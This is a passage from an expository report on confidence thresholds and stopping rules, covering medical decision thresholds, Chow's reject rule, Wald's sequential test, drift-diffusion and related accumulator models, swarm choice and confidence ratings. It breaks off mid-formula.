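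$$P_t = \frac{1}{1+B/H} = \frac{H}{H+B}$$

This is the same formula as before, with $H$ as the loss. Benefit and harm are both measured relative to not treating, so not treating counts as zero even if the untreated disease is terrible. When the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 0.1, so the doctor should treat a patient whose chance of having the disease is above 10%, even if the patient is probably healthy.

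Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for cases where a doctor can order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and follow the result between them. Suppose the benefit of treatment is 4, the harm is 1, and the test's risk is 0.1 on the same scale. Suppose also that the test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. The doctor should treat above a 20% probability of disease if there is no test, but should test between about 5% and 62% if there is one. A patient with a 40% probability should therefore be treated at once if no test is available and tested first if one is. If the test's risk rises to 0.5, the range for testing shrinks to between about 16% and 31%.

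The thresholds also depend on how the patient values the outcomes. Suppose a treatment seriously harms 2% of the people who take it and prevents serious illness in 20% of those who have the disease. If a patient considers the treatment's harm and the illness equally bad, the threshold is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. If another patient considers the harm twice as bad as the illness, the threshold is 20%. At a 15% probability of disease, the first patient should accept the treatment and the second should decline it, even though neither is mistaken about the medicine.

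Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors' actual thresholds often differ implausibly from the model's. This may be partly because doctors do not maximize expected utility and partly because analysts leave out patients' values. Analysts have also misapplied the formula to conditions such as recurrent blood clots, where the event that treatment should prevent is itself the diagnosis, so they count the same event both as a probability and as a harm.

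### Refusing to classify

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an item. Suppose a machine reads handwritten digits on envelopes. A misread digit costs 1, and sending the envelope to a human sorter costs $r$. If the most probable digit has probability $c$, accepting it costs $1-c$ on average, so the machine should accept it when $c \ge 1-r$. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states Chow's rule in this form. At $r=0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. The formula $L/(L+B)$ also gives 0.8, because compared with refusing, a correct reading saves 0.2 ($B$) and a wrong one loses 0.8 ($L$).

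If human sorting costs at least 0.9 times as much as an error, the machine should never refuse, because the most probable of the ten digits always has a probability of at least 0.1. With only two possible labels, the machine should never refuse if refusing costs at least half as much as an error.

A stricter threshold also rejects correct answers. If the machine's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.81, about 80 of every 100 additional envelopes it refuses would have gone to the right place. Chow showed that the machine's error rate can be calculated from how often it refuses at each threshold, because each level of confidence corresponds to a known chance of error. This works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and reports better results on satellite and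 aerial images with a separate threshold for each class.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing such a threshold into the instructions of tests for language models. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering is worthwhile when confidence exceeds $t$. At $t=0.8$ the penalty is 4, as in the opening example. Most existing tests score both wrong answers and abstentions 0, which makes the threshold zero, so a model does best by always guessing.

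In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) shows that this scoring is Chow's problem in different units. At $t=0.8$, an abstention scores 1 point below a perfect score and a wrong answer scores 5 points below. Dividing by 5 gives a loss of 0.2 for abstaining and 1 for an error.

Jiang also calculates how much being able to abstain helps a learner inferring yes-or-no answers from error-free examples. It doesn't help when the confidence threshold $t$ is 0.5 or lower. Above that, it can reduce the learner's worst-case expected loss by a factor of at most $1/(2(1-t))$, which is 5 at a threshold of 0.9. A learner looking for a cutoff on a line benefits by roughly that much, because it can abstain in the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". If the "yes" answers instead form an interval, the benefit stays small at any threshold, given enough examples. A short interval could lie between any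 two neighbouring "no" examples, so a learner that abstained wherever it might be wrong would hardly ever answer.

### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

An agent that can keep looking has to decide after each observation whether to accept one of two hypotheses or look again. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the standard *stopping rule* for this problem, the *sequential probability ratio test*. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, the theory developed from work on testing military equipment during the Second World War. Inspectors already had schemes in which they drew a second sample only if the first was inconclusive, and Wald's test applies the same idea after every observation.

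The test measures evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. After $n$ observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the total evidence for hypothesis $H_1$ over $H_0$ is

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)}.$$

The agent fixes an upper and a lower bound in advance and starts a running total at zero. After each observation, it adds that observation's log-likelihood ratio to the total. It accepts $H_1$ if the total reaches the upper bound, accepts $H_0$ if the total reaches the lower bound, and otherwise makes another observation.

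These bounds express a confidence threshold in log odds. If the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, $\Lambda_n$ is the logarithm of the odds on $H_1$. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so the bounds lie at plus and minus $\log 19$, or about 2.94. If the hypotheses are not equally likely beforehand, the total starts at the log of the prior odds. Adding each new piece of evidence to the old total in this way is correct only when the truth stays fixed. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, show that the agent should give older evidence less weight if the truth can change.

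When $H_0$ is true, an agent that accepts $H_1$ only at a likelihood ratio of 19 or more will do so at most one time in 19, whatever the prior. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes, proves this bound.

### Which way is the coin biased?

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, both equally likely beforehand, and an agent wants to be 95% confident before it says which. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds are $1.5^{\,h-t}$, so they depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. Eight heads in a row are as convincing as 58 heads and 50 tails.

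A lead of 7 gives odds of 17.1 and a confidence of 94.5%, just below the threshold. A lead of 8 gives odds of 25.6 and a confidence of 96.2%. The agent therefore stops at a lead of 8 in either direction and is right about 96% of the time. This is slightly above the threshold because the lead can only change in whole steps.

Wald also found a simple way to calculate the average number of tosses. If the coin favours heads, the agent finishes 8 ahead with probability 0.962 and 8 behind with probability 0.038, so the average final lead is 7.4. Each toss adds 0.2 to the lead on average. The agent therefore needs about 37 tosses on average ($7.4/0.2$).

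An agent that fixed the number of tosses in advance and went with the majority would need 79 tosses to be right as often as the sequential test, since 77 fall just short. The sequential test uses 53% fewer tosses on average because it stops early when the evidence happens to be clear. However, its length is unpredictable, and about 7% of runs go beyond 79 tosses.

The saving depends on the required accuracy. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated that, when evidence arrives continuously and the limits on both kinds of error are equal, the saving is 41% at an accuracy of 80%, 51% at 95% and 58% at 99%. With equal limits it always lies between 36% and 75%, but it approaches 75% so slowly that even a saving of 70% requires an error rate of about two in ten million. When the limits are tiny but very unequal, the saving can almost disappear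 under the hypothesis that takes longer to establish.

A different prior changes the required lead. If the agent is already 90% sure that the coin favours heads, it should stop at a lead of 2 heads or 13 tails. The confidence threshold is still 0.95 in both directions, but the agent starts much closer to the heads bound.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that under their assumptions an agent can't improve on fixed bounds by demanding a large lead early on and a smaller one later, or by always making at least twenty tosses. If another test makes each kind of error no more often than the sequential probability ratio test, it needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The 2003 lecture notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected to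 save observations under one hypothesis by accepting more of them under the other.

The theorem assumes exactly two hypotheses, each of which gives exact probabilities for every observation. It also assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same distribution and that the agent can make as many as it likes. A deadline or a coin of unknown bias would break these assumptions, and a fixed bound might not be best.

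Wald and Wolfowitz assign a loss to each observation and to each kind of error, then look for the rule with the lowest average total loss. After every observation, the agent compares the expected loss from stopping now with the expected loss from continuing. Losses from earlier observations are the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison. Each new observation is an independent draw and adds the same loss, so an agent with the same confidence faces the same prospects after five observations as after fifty. The comparison therefore depends only on confidence. Continuing is worthwhile within some middle range of confidence, whose ends are the two bounds.

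A test with the lowest total cost cannot have a rival that makes no more errors and uses fewer observations, because the rival's total would be lower at the same costs per error and observation. Wald and Wolfowitz establish the result for each hypothesis separately by showing that, for any prior, there are costs at which the same test is best. When the prior puts nearly all its probability on one hypothesis, the average depends almost entirely on that hypothesis. In *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Skibinsky (1963) found and filled gaps in the original proof, including a nearly circular step, without weakening the theorem.

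Wald proved that any test with a given error rate must gather a minimum amount of evidence on average. In the coin example, an error rate of 3.8% with either coin requires an average log-likelihood ratio of at least 3.0. Each toss supplies 0.081 on average, so any test needs at least 37 tosses on average. The lead-of-8 rule achieves this minimum because it always stops exactly on a bound. In other problems, the last observation may carry the total past the bound by varying amounts, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that this variation accounts for the whole gap between the test and Wald's limit.

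### How many tosses is an error worth?

So far the agent has wanted to be 95% confident. If each toss has a price and the agent knows how bad a wrong call would be, these two numbers determine the best threshold. In many problems the threshold is hard to calculate and statisticians approximate it, but Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) give an exact formula for coins like this one in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*. They draw each possible combination of heads and tails as a square on a grid, and define a strategy by the squares on which the agent stops. They then add and remove stopping squares to turn any strategy into a fixed-lead rule, while raising the average loss by no more than an arbitrarily small amount.

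The table applies their formula to the 60/40 coin. The loss from a wrong call is given in tosses, so a loss of 100 is as bad as having to make 100 tosses.

| Loss from a wrong call | Best lead | Confidence when stopping | Average tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (guess) | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 84% | 13 |
| 400 | 8 | 96% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 99% | 54 |

When an error is as bad as 5 tosses, guessing loses 2.5 on average. One toss would reduce the expected loss from errors to 2 but add a loss of 1 for the toss itself, so the agent shouldn't toss at all. At the other end of the table, raising the loss from 400 to 1,000 adds only 3 to the best lead. Each extra step in the lead multiplies the odds by 1.5, so confidence rises quickly when the agent waits for a larger lead.

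Raising the cost of each toss lowers the best threshold, just as making an error less serious does. If an error is as bad as 400 tosses and the cost of each toss quadruples, the error becomes only as bad as 100 tosses, and the best threshold falls from 96% to 84%.

This also explains why people may demand more confidence when the stakes are higher, even though multiplying both $B$ and $L$ by ten left the threshold for a single decision unchanged. Higher stakes make further evidence more valuable, so if evidence is no harder to obtain, the agent should gather more of it before acting.

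The best threshold also depends on the quality of the evidence. If a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time and an error is as bad as 400 tosses, the best lead at which to stop is 6. The agent then stops at 99.4% confidence after about 15 tosses, compared with 96.2% after 37 tosses of the 60/40 coin. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but it needs fewer tosses of the 70/30 coin to reach a given confidence. This agrees with Lewis's view that the decision to stop should depend on what more thinking could achieve. However, the threshold is still fixed for a given coin and a given badness of error relative to a toss.

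### A threshold made of preferences

The two-condition rule treats motivation strength and the confidence threshold as separate inputs. In statistical decision theory, both come from the agent's utilities. If the gain from a right answer rises from 1 to 4 while the loss from a wrong one stays at 4, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A bigger reward thus strengthens the agent's motivation to answer and lowers the confidence it needs. An experimenter who raises the reward to change only motivation will probably change the threshold as well.

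If waiting is worth zero, using a single threshold for every option also makes the strong assumption that the loss from failure is proportional to the gain from success. In the report's first worked example, success was worth 10 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C. A threshold of 0.80 is right for all three only if failure loses four times as much as success gains, which is 40, 24 and 8 respectively. If every failure loses 8 instead, the right thresholds are 0.44 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.80 for C.

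With confidences of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, all three options now pass. The two-condition rule would select A because the agent wants it most, but A has an expected value of only 2.8, while B has 4.6. An option that passes a threshold derived in this way is better than waiting, but not necessarily better than the other options. Chow's rule avoids this problem because every correct label is equally good and every error equally bad, so the most probable label also has the highest expected value.

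If an agent's preferences set its threshold, an observer can try to infer the preferences from the threshold. An agent that minimizes its average loss and always stops at a lead of 8 with the 60/40 coin must regard a wrong call as roughly 330 to 470 times as bad as a toss. But this inference depends on what the agent believes about the coin. If it mistakenly believes the coin is 70/30, the same behaviour implies that it regards a wrong call as roughly 1,700 to 3,900 times as bad.

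## Evidence-accumulation models: choice and commitment in one process

In Wald's test of the coin, one running total determines both what the agent concludes about the coin and when. Psychologists model quick decisions by people and animals the same way, such as whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right. In *evidence accumulation* models, the agent adds up noisy evidence over time and commits when the total reaches a *bound*. Psychologists want these models to explain how long individual decisions take, why some are wrong, and why people feel surer of some than of others.

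### The drift-diffusion model

The best known of these models is the *drift-diffusion model*. It follows a single quantity $x$, the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other. Over a very short time $dt$, $x$ changes by

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW.$$

The *drift rate* $v$ is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the right option, which in this model is the option the evidence drifts towards. The size of the noise is $s$, and $dW$ is a random number with mean zero and variance $dt$.

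Suppose $v$ and $s$ are both 1 and time is in seconds. In a hundredth of a second, the drift adds 0.01 to $x$, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.1, so evidence from so short an interval is nearly useless. Over nine seconds, the drift adds 9, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about 3. Waiting makes the evidence more reliable because the drift grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time.

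The total starts at zero, midway between bounds at $+a$ and $-a$. The agent chooses the first option if the total reaches $+a$ first, and the second if it reaches $-a$ first. If the first option is right but noise carries the total to $-a$ first, the agent makes an error.

Response time also includes *non-decision time*, the time a person needs to take in the stimulus and make the movement. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* splits response time into these two periods and the time to decide. If the two periods take 0.4 seconds together, a response after 1.2 seconds leaves 0.8 seconds for the decision. Non-decision time delays every response without affecting accuracy.

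Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the formulas for accuracy and mean decision time:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

The second formula follows from the first by the argument Wald used for the coin. With $v$, $s$ and $a$ all equal to 1, the total ends at $+1$ on 88% of trials and at $-1$ on 12%, so its average final value is 0.76. The total rises by 1 per second on average, so the average decision takes 0.76 seconds. The table gives other cases, all with $s=1$.

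| Drift rate | Bound | Accuracy | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

Doubling the bound from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88% to 98%, but the average decision takes two and a half times as long. Doubling the drift rate instead gives the same accuracy and makes decisions faster. Researchers can therefore use accuracy and response times together, but not accuracy alone, to tell whether someone is cautious or has good evidence.

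As with the coin, waiting for the evidence to reach a bound is more accurate than stopping at a fixed time. An agent that always stopped after 0.76 seconds and picked whichever option was ahead would be right 81% of the time, compared with 88% for one that waited for the bound.

In this simple version, errors take as long on average as correct choices, but people's decisions often don't fit this pattern. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) compares the prediction with food choices that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel recorded. For a given pair of foods, people were quicker on average when they picked the more commonly chosen one.

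An evidence-accumulation model can produce slow errors if its drift rate varies from trial to trial, because most errors then happen on trials with weak drift, which also take longer. It can produce fast errors if its starting point varies, since a path that begins near the wrong bound may cross it almost at once. Both kinds of variability are plausible, and Ratcliff's extended model includes them. But because the model can then produce either pattern, fitting one of them gives it little support.

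### Both conditions in one number

At any moment, the sign of $x$ shows which option is ahead, and $|x|$ is the size of its lead. The agent commits when the lead reaches $a$. This has the form of the two-condition rule, where the bound that $x$ reaches determines the choice and the time $x$ reaches it determines when the agent commits.

A single total works well for judging dots, where the agent is most motivated to give the answer it thinks most likely. But it can't represent wanting and confidence separately when they disagree. In the report's first example, the agent wanted option A more than option B (10 versus 6) but was less confident in it (60% versus 90%). To put that agent into a drift-diffusion model, a researcher must first decide how to combine these four numbers into one drift rate, and that decision settles most of the question of how wanting and confidence lead to commitment.

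With fixed bounds, the diffusion model also always produces a choice eventually. Even with no drift, noise carries the total to one bound or the other, after one second on average if $a$ and $s$ are both 1. Noise therefore breaks the tie in what Nahmias calls close calls, where an agent following the two-condition rule might never choose.

### When a bound on evidence is a threshold on confidence

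If the agent knows how strong the drift is and only its direction is in doubt, $x$ translates directly into confidence. As Bogacz and colleagues explain, the diffusion model is what the sequential probability ratio test becomes when observations arrive continuously, and $x$ is proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If both options are equally likely beforehand, the log odds on the leading option are $2v|x|/s^2$. Confidence at the bound is then

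$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va/s^2}},$$

which is also the formula for accuracy. With $v$ and $s$ equal to 1, a bound at 1 is a confidence threshold of 88%, and a threshold of 95% requires a bound at 1.47.

As in Wald's test, prior odds set the starting point. If the first option has a prior probability of 73%, the total starts at 0.5. With bounds at 1 and $-1$, the agent is right 97% of the time when the first option is correct and 64% of the time when the second is. Overall, it is still right 88% of the time, because its confidence is 88% at either bound. The average decision takes 0.53 seconds instead of 0.76.

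Now suppose that the total starts at 0.5 only because the agent would like the first option to be right, and both options are equally likely. The agent then needs only 0.5 units of real evidence to reach the first option's bound, enough to justify 73% confidence, but 1.5 units to reach the other bound, enough to justify 95%. Although the bounds look symmetrical, the agent is applying a lower confidence threshold to the option it favours, which is one precise form that wishful thinking could take.

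The equivalence also fails when difficulty varies and the agent cannot tell which decisions are hard. Suppose half of its decisions have a drift rate of 2 and half a drift rate of 0.5, with $s=1$ and bounds at 1 and $-1$. If the total reaches the bound at 1 after a quarter of a second, the agent should be 90% confident. If it takes one second, the agent should be 82% confident, and if it takes two seconds, 75%. A slow rise suggests that the decision is one of the hard ones, where noise leads to more errors. To always commit at 90% confidence, this agent would need a bound that starts near 0.9 and rises towards 2.2 over time.

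### Races between separate accumulators

In a *race model*, each option has its own accumulator, and the agent chooses the option whose accumulator reaches its bound first. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) describes versions in which each accumulator rises at a constant speed within a decision, and only the starting point and speed vary randomly between decisions. For example, an accumulator that starts 4 units from its bound and rises by 2 units a second reaches it after 2 seconds. It finishes before one that starts only 3 units away but rises by 1 unit a second, which takes 3 seconds.

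Race models extend easily to any number of options, but their stopping rule ignores the evidence for the losing options. For example, an agent watching the 60/40 coin might decide which side it favours as soon as it has seen eight heads or eight tails. Eight heads and no tails justify 96% confidence that the coin favours heads, while eight heads and seven tails justify only 60%. The agent chooses heads in both cases, so its bound does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence.

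Bogacz and colleagues show that the race model is the only one of their six models that does not reduce to the drift-diffusion model under suitable settings. It is also less efficient, because it ignores the fact that evidence for one option is evidence against the other when exactly one of the two is right. This inefficiency matters less when several options could all turn out well, as with restaurants, because evidence for one need not be evidence against another.

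### Accumulators that inhibit each other

Usher and McClelland's model of *mutual inhibition* (2001) keeps separate accumulators but lets each push the other down. Each total also leaks, so that it fades unless new input keeps it up. In the simplified version that Bogacz and colleagues analyse, with inputs $I_1$ and $I_2$, leak $k$ and inhibition $w$, the totals change according to

$$dy_1 = (-k\,y_1 - w\,y_2 + I_1)\,dt + \text{noise}, \qquad dy_2 = (-k\,y_2 - w\,y_1 + I_2)\,dt + \text{noise}.$$

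Subtracting one equation from the other gives the change in the lead $x = y_1 - y_2$:

$$dx = \big((w-k)\,x + I_1 - I_2\big)\,dt + \text{noise}$$

When inhibition and leak are equal, the first term disappears and the lead follows a drift-diffusion process whose drift rate is the difference between the inputs. If inhibition is stronger than leak, a lead tends to grow, so early evidence counts most. If leak is stronger, old evidence fades and recent evidence counts most.

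Adding the equations shows that the sum of the two totals settles near $(I_1+I_2)/(k+w)$. With $k$ and $w$ both equal to 5, inputs of 4 and 3 give a sum of 0.7, and inputs of 6 and 5 give a sum of 1.1. Suppose the agent commits when either total reaches 1. Ignoring noise in the sum, the winner then needs a lead of 1.3 with the first pair of inputs but only 0.9 with the second. Stronger inputs therefore lower the lead the agent requires, even though the difference between them is the same. On this model, people should choose faster but less accurately when both options have stronger support.

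Other versions put the inhibition elsewhere. In feedforward inhibition, the evidence for each option directly reduces the rival's total. If it lowers the rival's total by as much as it raises its own option's total, the two totals change by equal and opposite amounts, so the model is again a drift-diffusion process. In pooled inhibition, both accumulators excite a common group of inhibitory cells, which suppresses both accumulators.

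### Accumulating preference

In Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's *decision field theory* (1993), the agent adds up preference instead of evidence about which option is correct. When someone chooses between two flats, in the theory, their attention moves between considerations such as the commute and the size of the kitchen. At each moment, they add to their preference for each flat according to how it compares on whatever they are thinking about.

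Suppose the first flat is ahead by 3 on location and behind by 2 on space. If the person thinks about location 60% of the time and space the rest, preference for the first flat grows by 1 per unit of time on average ($0.6\times3 - 0.4\times2$). If they think about location 40% of the time, the average growth is zero, and they may choose either flat. A shift in attention can therefore change the choice without any new information about the flats.

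Bogacz and colleagues write the underlying process as

$$dx = (\lambda x + A)\,dt + c\,dW,$$

where $A$ is the average input and $c$ is the size of the noise. The term $\lambda x$ makes a lead grow faster or fade, depending on the sign of $\lambda$. Busemeyer and Townsend proposed that rewards for correct responses raise $\lambda$ and punishments for errors lower it. With $A=1$ and $\lambda=-1$, preference settles around 1. If the bound is at 2, only noise can carry it over, and the person may stay undecided for a long time despite steadily leaning one way.

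The bound here is a threshold on how much more the agent wants one option than the other, so this single threshold serves as both the motivation condition and the confidence condition. The model does not require a probability of being right. Someone could reach the bound with a strong preference for the first flat and still doubt that they would be happy there.

### Two good options and two poor ones

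Researchers also apply the drift-diffusion model to choices between goods, where the right option is the one the person values more. They usually make the drift rate proportional to the difference in value. A choice between snacks worth 9 and 8 should then take as long as a choice between snacks worth 2 and 1. Two equally valued snacks give no drift, so the mean decision time is $a^2/s^2$ whether the person loves both or barely wants either. Steverson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure*, call this a "stark prediction" and point to evidence against it.

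A race makes the opposite prediction, that choices between better options are faster. With a bound at 10 and no noise, the totals for two snacks reach the bound in 5 seconds if each rises by 2 a second, and in 1.25 seconds if each rises by 8. Mutual inhibition also speeds up these choices, because it lowers the lead required.

The evidence favours sensitivity to total value. *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) reanalysed 40 datasets while controlling for the difference in value. Response times fell by about 3% for each standard deviation increase in total value, and by about 4% in choices between equal options. The effect was close to zero when the options were numbers or numerical gambles, so it may depend on how people perceive or imagine value.

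The effect on accuracy is harder to explain. If high value only lowered the bound, people would make more errors, and if it improved their evidence, they would make fewer. Pirrone and colleagues found lower accuracy at high totals when people judged which of two patches was brighter, but no consistent effect elsewhere, with accuracy rising in some datasets and falling in others. In simulations, accumulators with leak and inhibition mostly became less accurate as total value rose, but some became more accurate when the bound also fell over time. One mechanism could therefore produce both patterns, but the simulations do not yet explain why a particular task produces one or the other.

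Steverson and colleagues also asked whether choosing faster between good options might be sensible. If each second of delay subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, the best policy depends only on the difference in value between the options. If each second instead shrinks the reward by a percentage, delay takes more from a large reward than from a small one. At 5% a second, a person waiting for something worth 10 loses 0.5 in the first second, compared with 0.1 for something worth 2. When two options are equally good, comparing them further gains little, so the person should choose faster when both are more valuable.

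This account fits the response times, but so do others. Marshall, Reina and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making*, note that a nonlinear relation between reward size and utility could produce the same speeding, making the explanations hard to separate. A rewarding environment could also make people hurry, because time is worth more when the next reward will be large. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* tested this by varying the overall reward and the value of each pair separately. More valuable pairs led to faster choices, but the overall reward had no effect.

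### A swarm that waits for a good enough site

When a honeybee colony splits, the swarm has to agree on a new home. Scouts advertise the sites they have found with a waggle dance and interrupt dances for rival sites with a "stop" signal. Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, model the swarm by dividing its scouts into those committed to site A, those committed to site B, and those committed to neither. The swarm chooses a site when enough scouts commit to it.

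Suppose both sites have value $v$ (here a value, not a drift rate). Scouts discover sites and recruit others at rates equal to $v$, and abandon their site at rate $1/v$. If a fraction $u$ of the scouts is uncommitted, a small lead for one site grows at the rate

$$v\,u - \frac{1}{v}.$$

A lead grows only if recruitment outpaces abandonment, which requires enough uncommitted scouts to recruit. Stop signals supply them by sending committed scouts back into the uncommitted group. If $\sigma$ is the strength of stop-signalling, the deadlock between equal sites breaks when

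$$\sigma > \frac{4v^3}{(v^2-1)^2}.$$

To break a deadlock between two equal sites, stop-signalling must exceed 3.6 if the sites have value 2 and 1.7 if they have value 3. A swarm with a stop-signalling strength of 2.5 therefore stays deadlocked between two sites of value 2 but picks one of two sites of value 3 at random.

Deadlock is useful because a better site may still turn up. In one simulation, the swarm stayed split between two poor sites until scouts found a better third one, which the swarm then chose. If nothing better appears and the swarm is running low on energy, it can strengthen its stop-signalling until even a poor site becomes acceptable. In a related model, *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* finds that the time a swarm takes to choose among equally good sites falls as a power of their quality.

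Unlike the drift-diffusion model, the swarm's rule requires an option to have a minimum value. This minimum resembles Kruglanski's threshold on readiness more than a confidence threshold. Like the driver with two good roads home, a swarm that picks one of two equally good sites can be nearly certain that its choice is good enough without being confident that it is the best.

### Reading confidence from the process

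Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* that people's confidence varies a great deal, and that when they decide in their own time they are usually surer of their fast decisions. This is puzzling if bounds are fixed. If every decision ends when the lead reaches $a$, the evidence for the chosen option is always the same, so people should be equally confident in all their choices.

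One response is to keep confidence as the strength of evidence but change the model of the decision. In a race model, the winning accumulator always finishes at its bound, but the loser can be anywhere below it. If the bound is 10, the winner leads by 7 when the loser is at 3, but only by 1 when the loser is at 9. Slower decisions give the loser more time to climb, so they tend to end with a smaller lead and less confidence. *Are you sure?* (2024), which models drivers deciding whether to turn left through a gap in traffic, bases confidence on the loser's total in its race models and on the size of the lead in its diffusion models.

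A second response is to correct the evidence for the time taken, as the agent facing a mixture of easy and hard decisions should. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, divide the evidence by a power $\lambda$ of the accumulation time:

$$\text{confidence signal} = \frac{\text{evidence for the choice}}{(\text{time})^{\lambda}}$$

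Time makes no difference at $\lambda=0$, but at $\lambda=0.5$ the same evidence counts half as much after four seconds as after one. In a diffusion model, $\lambda=0.5$ gives the best correction if every drift rate is equally likely beforehand. With $s=1$, a lead of 1 then justifies 84% confidence after one second and 69% after four. People need not carry out the full calculation, and *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* proposes a simpler approximation to the probability of being correct.

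In the third account, evidence keeps building up after the choice. When the total reaches a bound, the brain is still processing what the eyes have just seen, and more evidence arrives while the hand moves. Suppose this extra accumulation lasts 0.4 seconds, with $v$, $s$ and $a$ all equal to 1. After a correct choice, the chosen option's lead grows from 1 to 1.4 on average. After an error, it shrinks to 0.6 on average, and about one time in six it changes sign, so the person now favours the other option. People are therefore more confident when they are right, even among equally difficult decisions.

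Evidence that arrives after a choice doesn't by itself explain why people are more confident in fast decisions. Pleskac and Busemeyer (2010) added variation in drift rate, so that a strong drift produces both a quick choice and a large gain in evidence afterwards. Their model correctly predicts that faster choices come with more confidence, but the predicted link is weaker than the one in their data.

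The accounts are compatible, and the best-fitting models combine them. Calder-Travis and colleagues had 48 people judge which of two flickering arrays contained more dots, and fitted ten versions of the diffusion model to their confidence ratings. All ten included evidence that arrives after the choice. The best-fitting version also lowered confidence for slower decisions, and *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* estimates that some such correction best describes about 82% of people. However, participants lowered their confidence too much. A slow decision gave little reason for extra doubt, because the average difference between the arrays stayed the same throughout and the best model needed no variation in how well people processed them.

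Hellmann and colleagues found support for a time correction in three of four experiments, and the fourth was inconclusive. Their model assumed that people also track how clearly they can see the stimulus. Without this assumption, the support was weaker and less consistent.

People can also be more or less confident in slower decisions, depending on whether the bound varies. If an experimenter asks for accuracy and people raise the bound from 1 to 2, they decide more slowly and are more confident, because they have gathered more evidence. When the bound stays at 2, people are less confident in their slower decisions. Pooling decisions made at the two bounds could hide both effects.

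Later evidence and time penalties, like the optimism that deciding can bring, can make a confidence rating given after the choice differ from the confidence threshold. Someone whose accumulated evidence reached a bound equivalent to 88% might report 94% half a second later, or 77% after an error. Calder-Travis and colleagues used only the order of each person's ratings, which avoids assumptions about how people use the scale but doesn't show what probability of being right their participants required before choosing.

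## Theory of the limits: when a fixed threshold is the wrong rule

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that fixed thresholds are best for an agent that knows how informative each observation is and can keep observing for as long as it likes before acting. A job seeker comparing two employers doesn't know how hard they are to tell apart, may risk far more by taking one job than the other, and can learn some facts about a job only after taking it. Any of these can make a fixed threshold the wrong rule.

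### A long wait as evidence

If someone has compared two flats for hours and still can't separate them, the flats are probably about equally good. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki, works out how this affects the best threshold. It compares two agents that receive noisy signals about the value of each option and lose a fixed amount of utility for each unit of time they spend deciding.

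A constant bound is best, as in Wald's test, for an agent that knows how much the options differ in value but not which is better. An agent that doesn't know the size of the difference should conclude, when its evidence stays balanced for a long time, that the options are nearly equal and that little depends on the choice. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this agent should stop once the expected difference in value reaches a level that keeps falling and approaches zero.

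After some time has passed, the best bound on the accumulated evidence is close to

$$b(t) = \frac{1}{2c\alpha^2\left(1/\sigma_0^2 + t/\alpha^2\right)},$$

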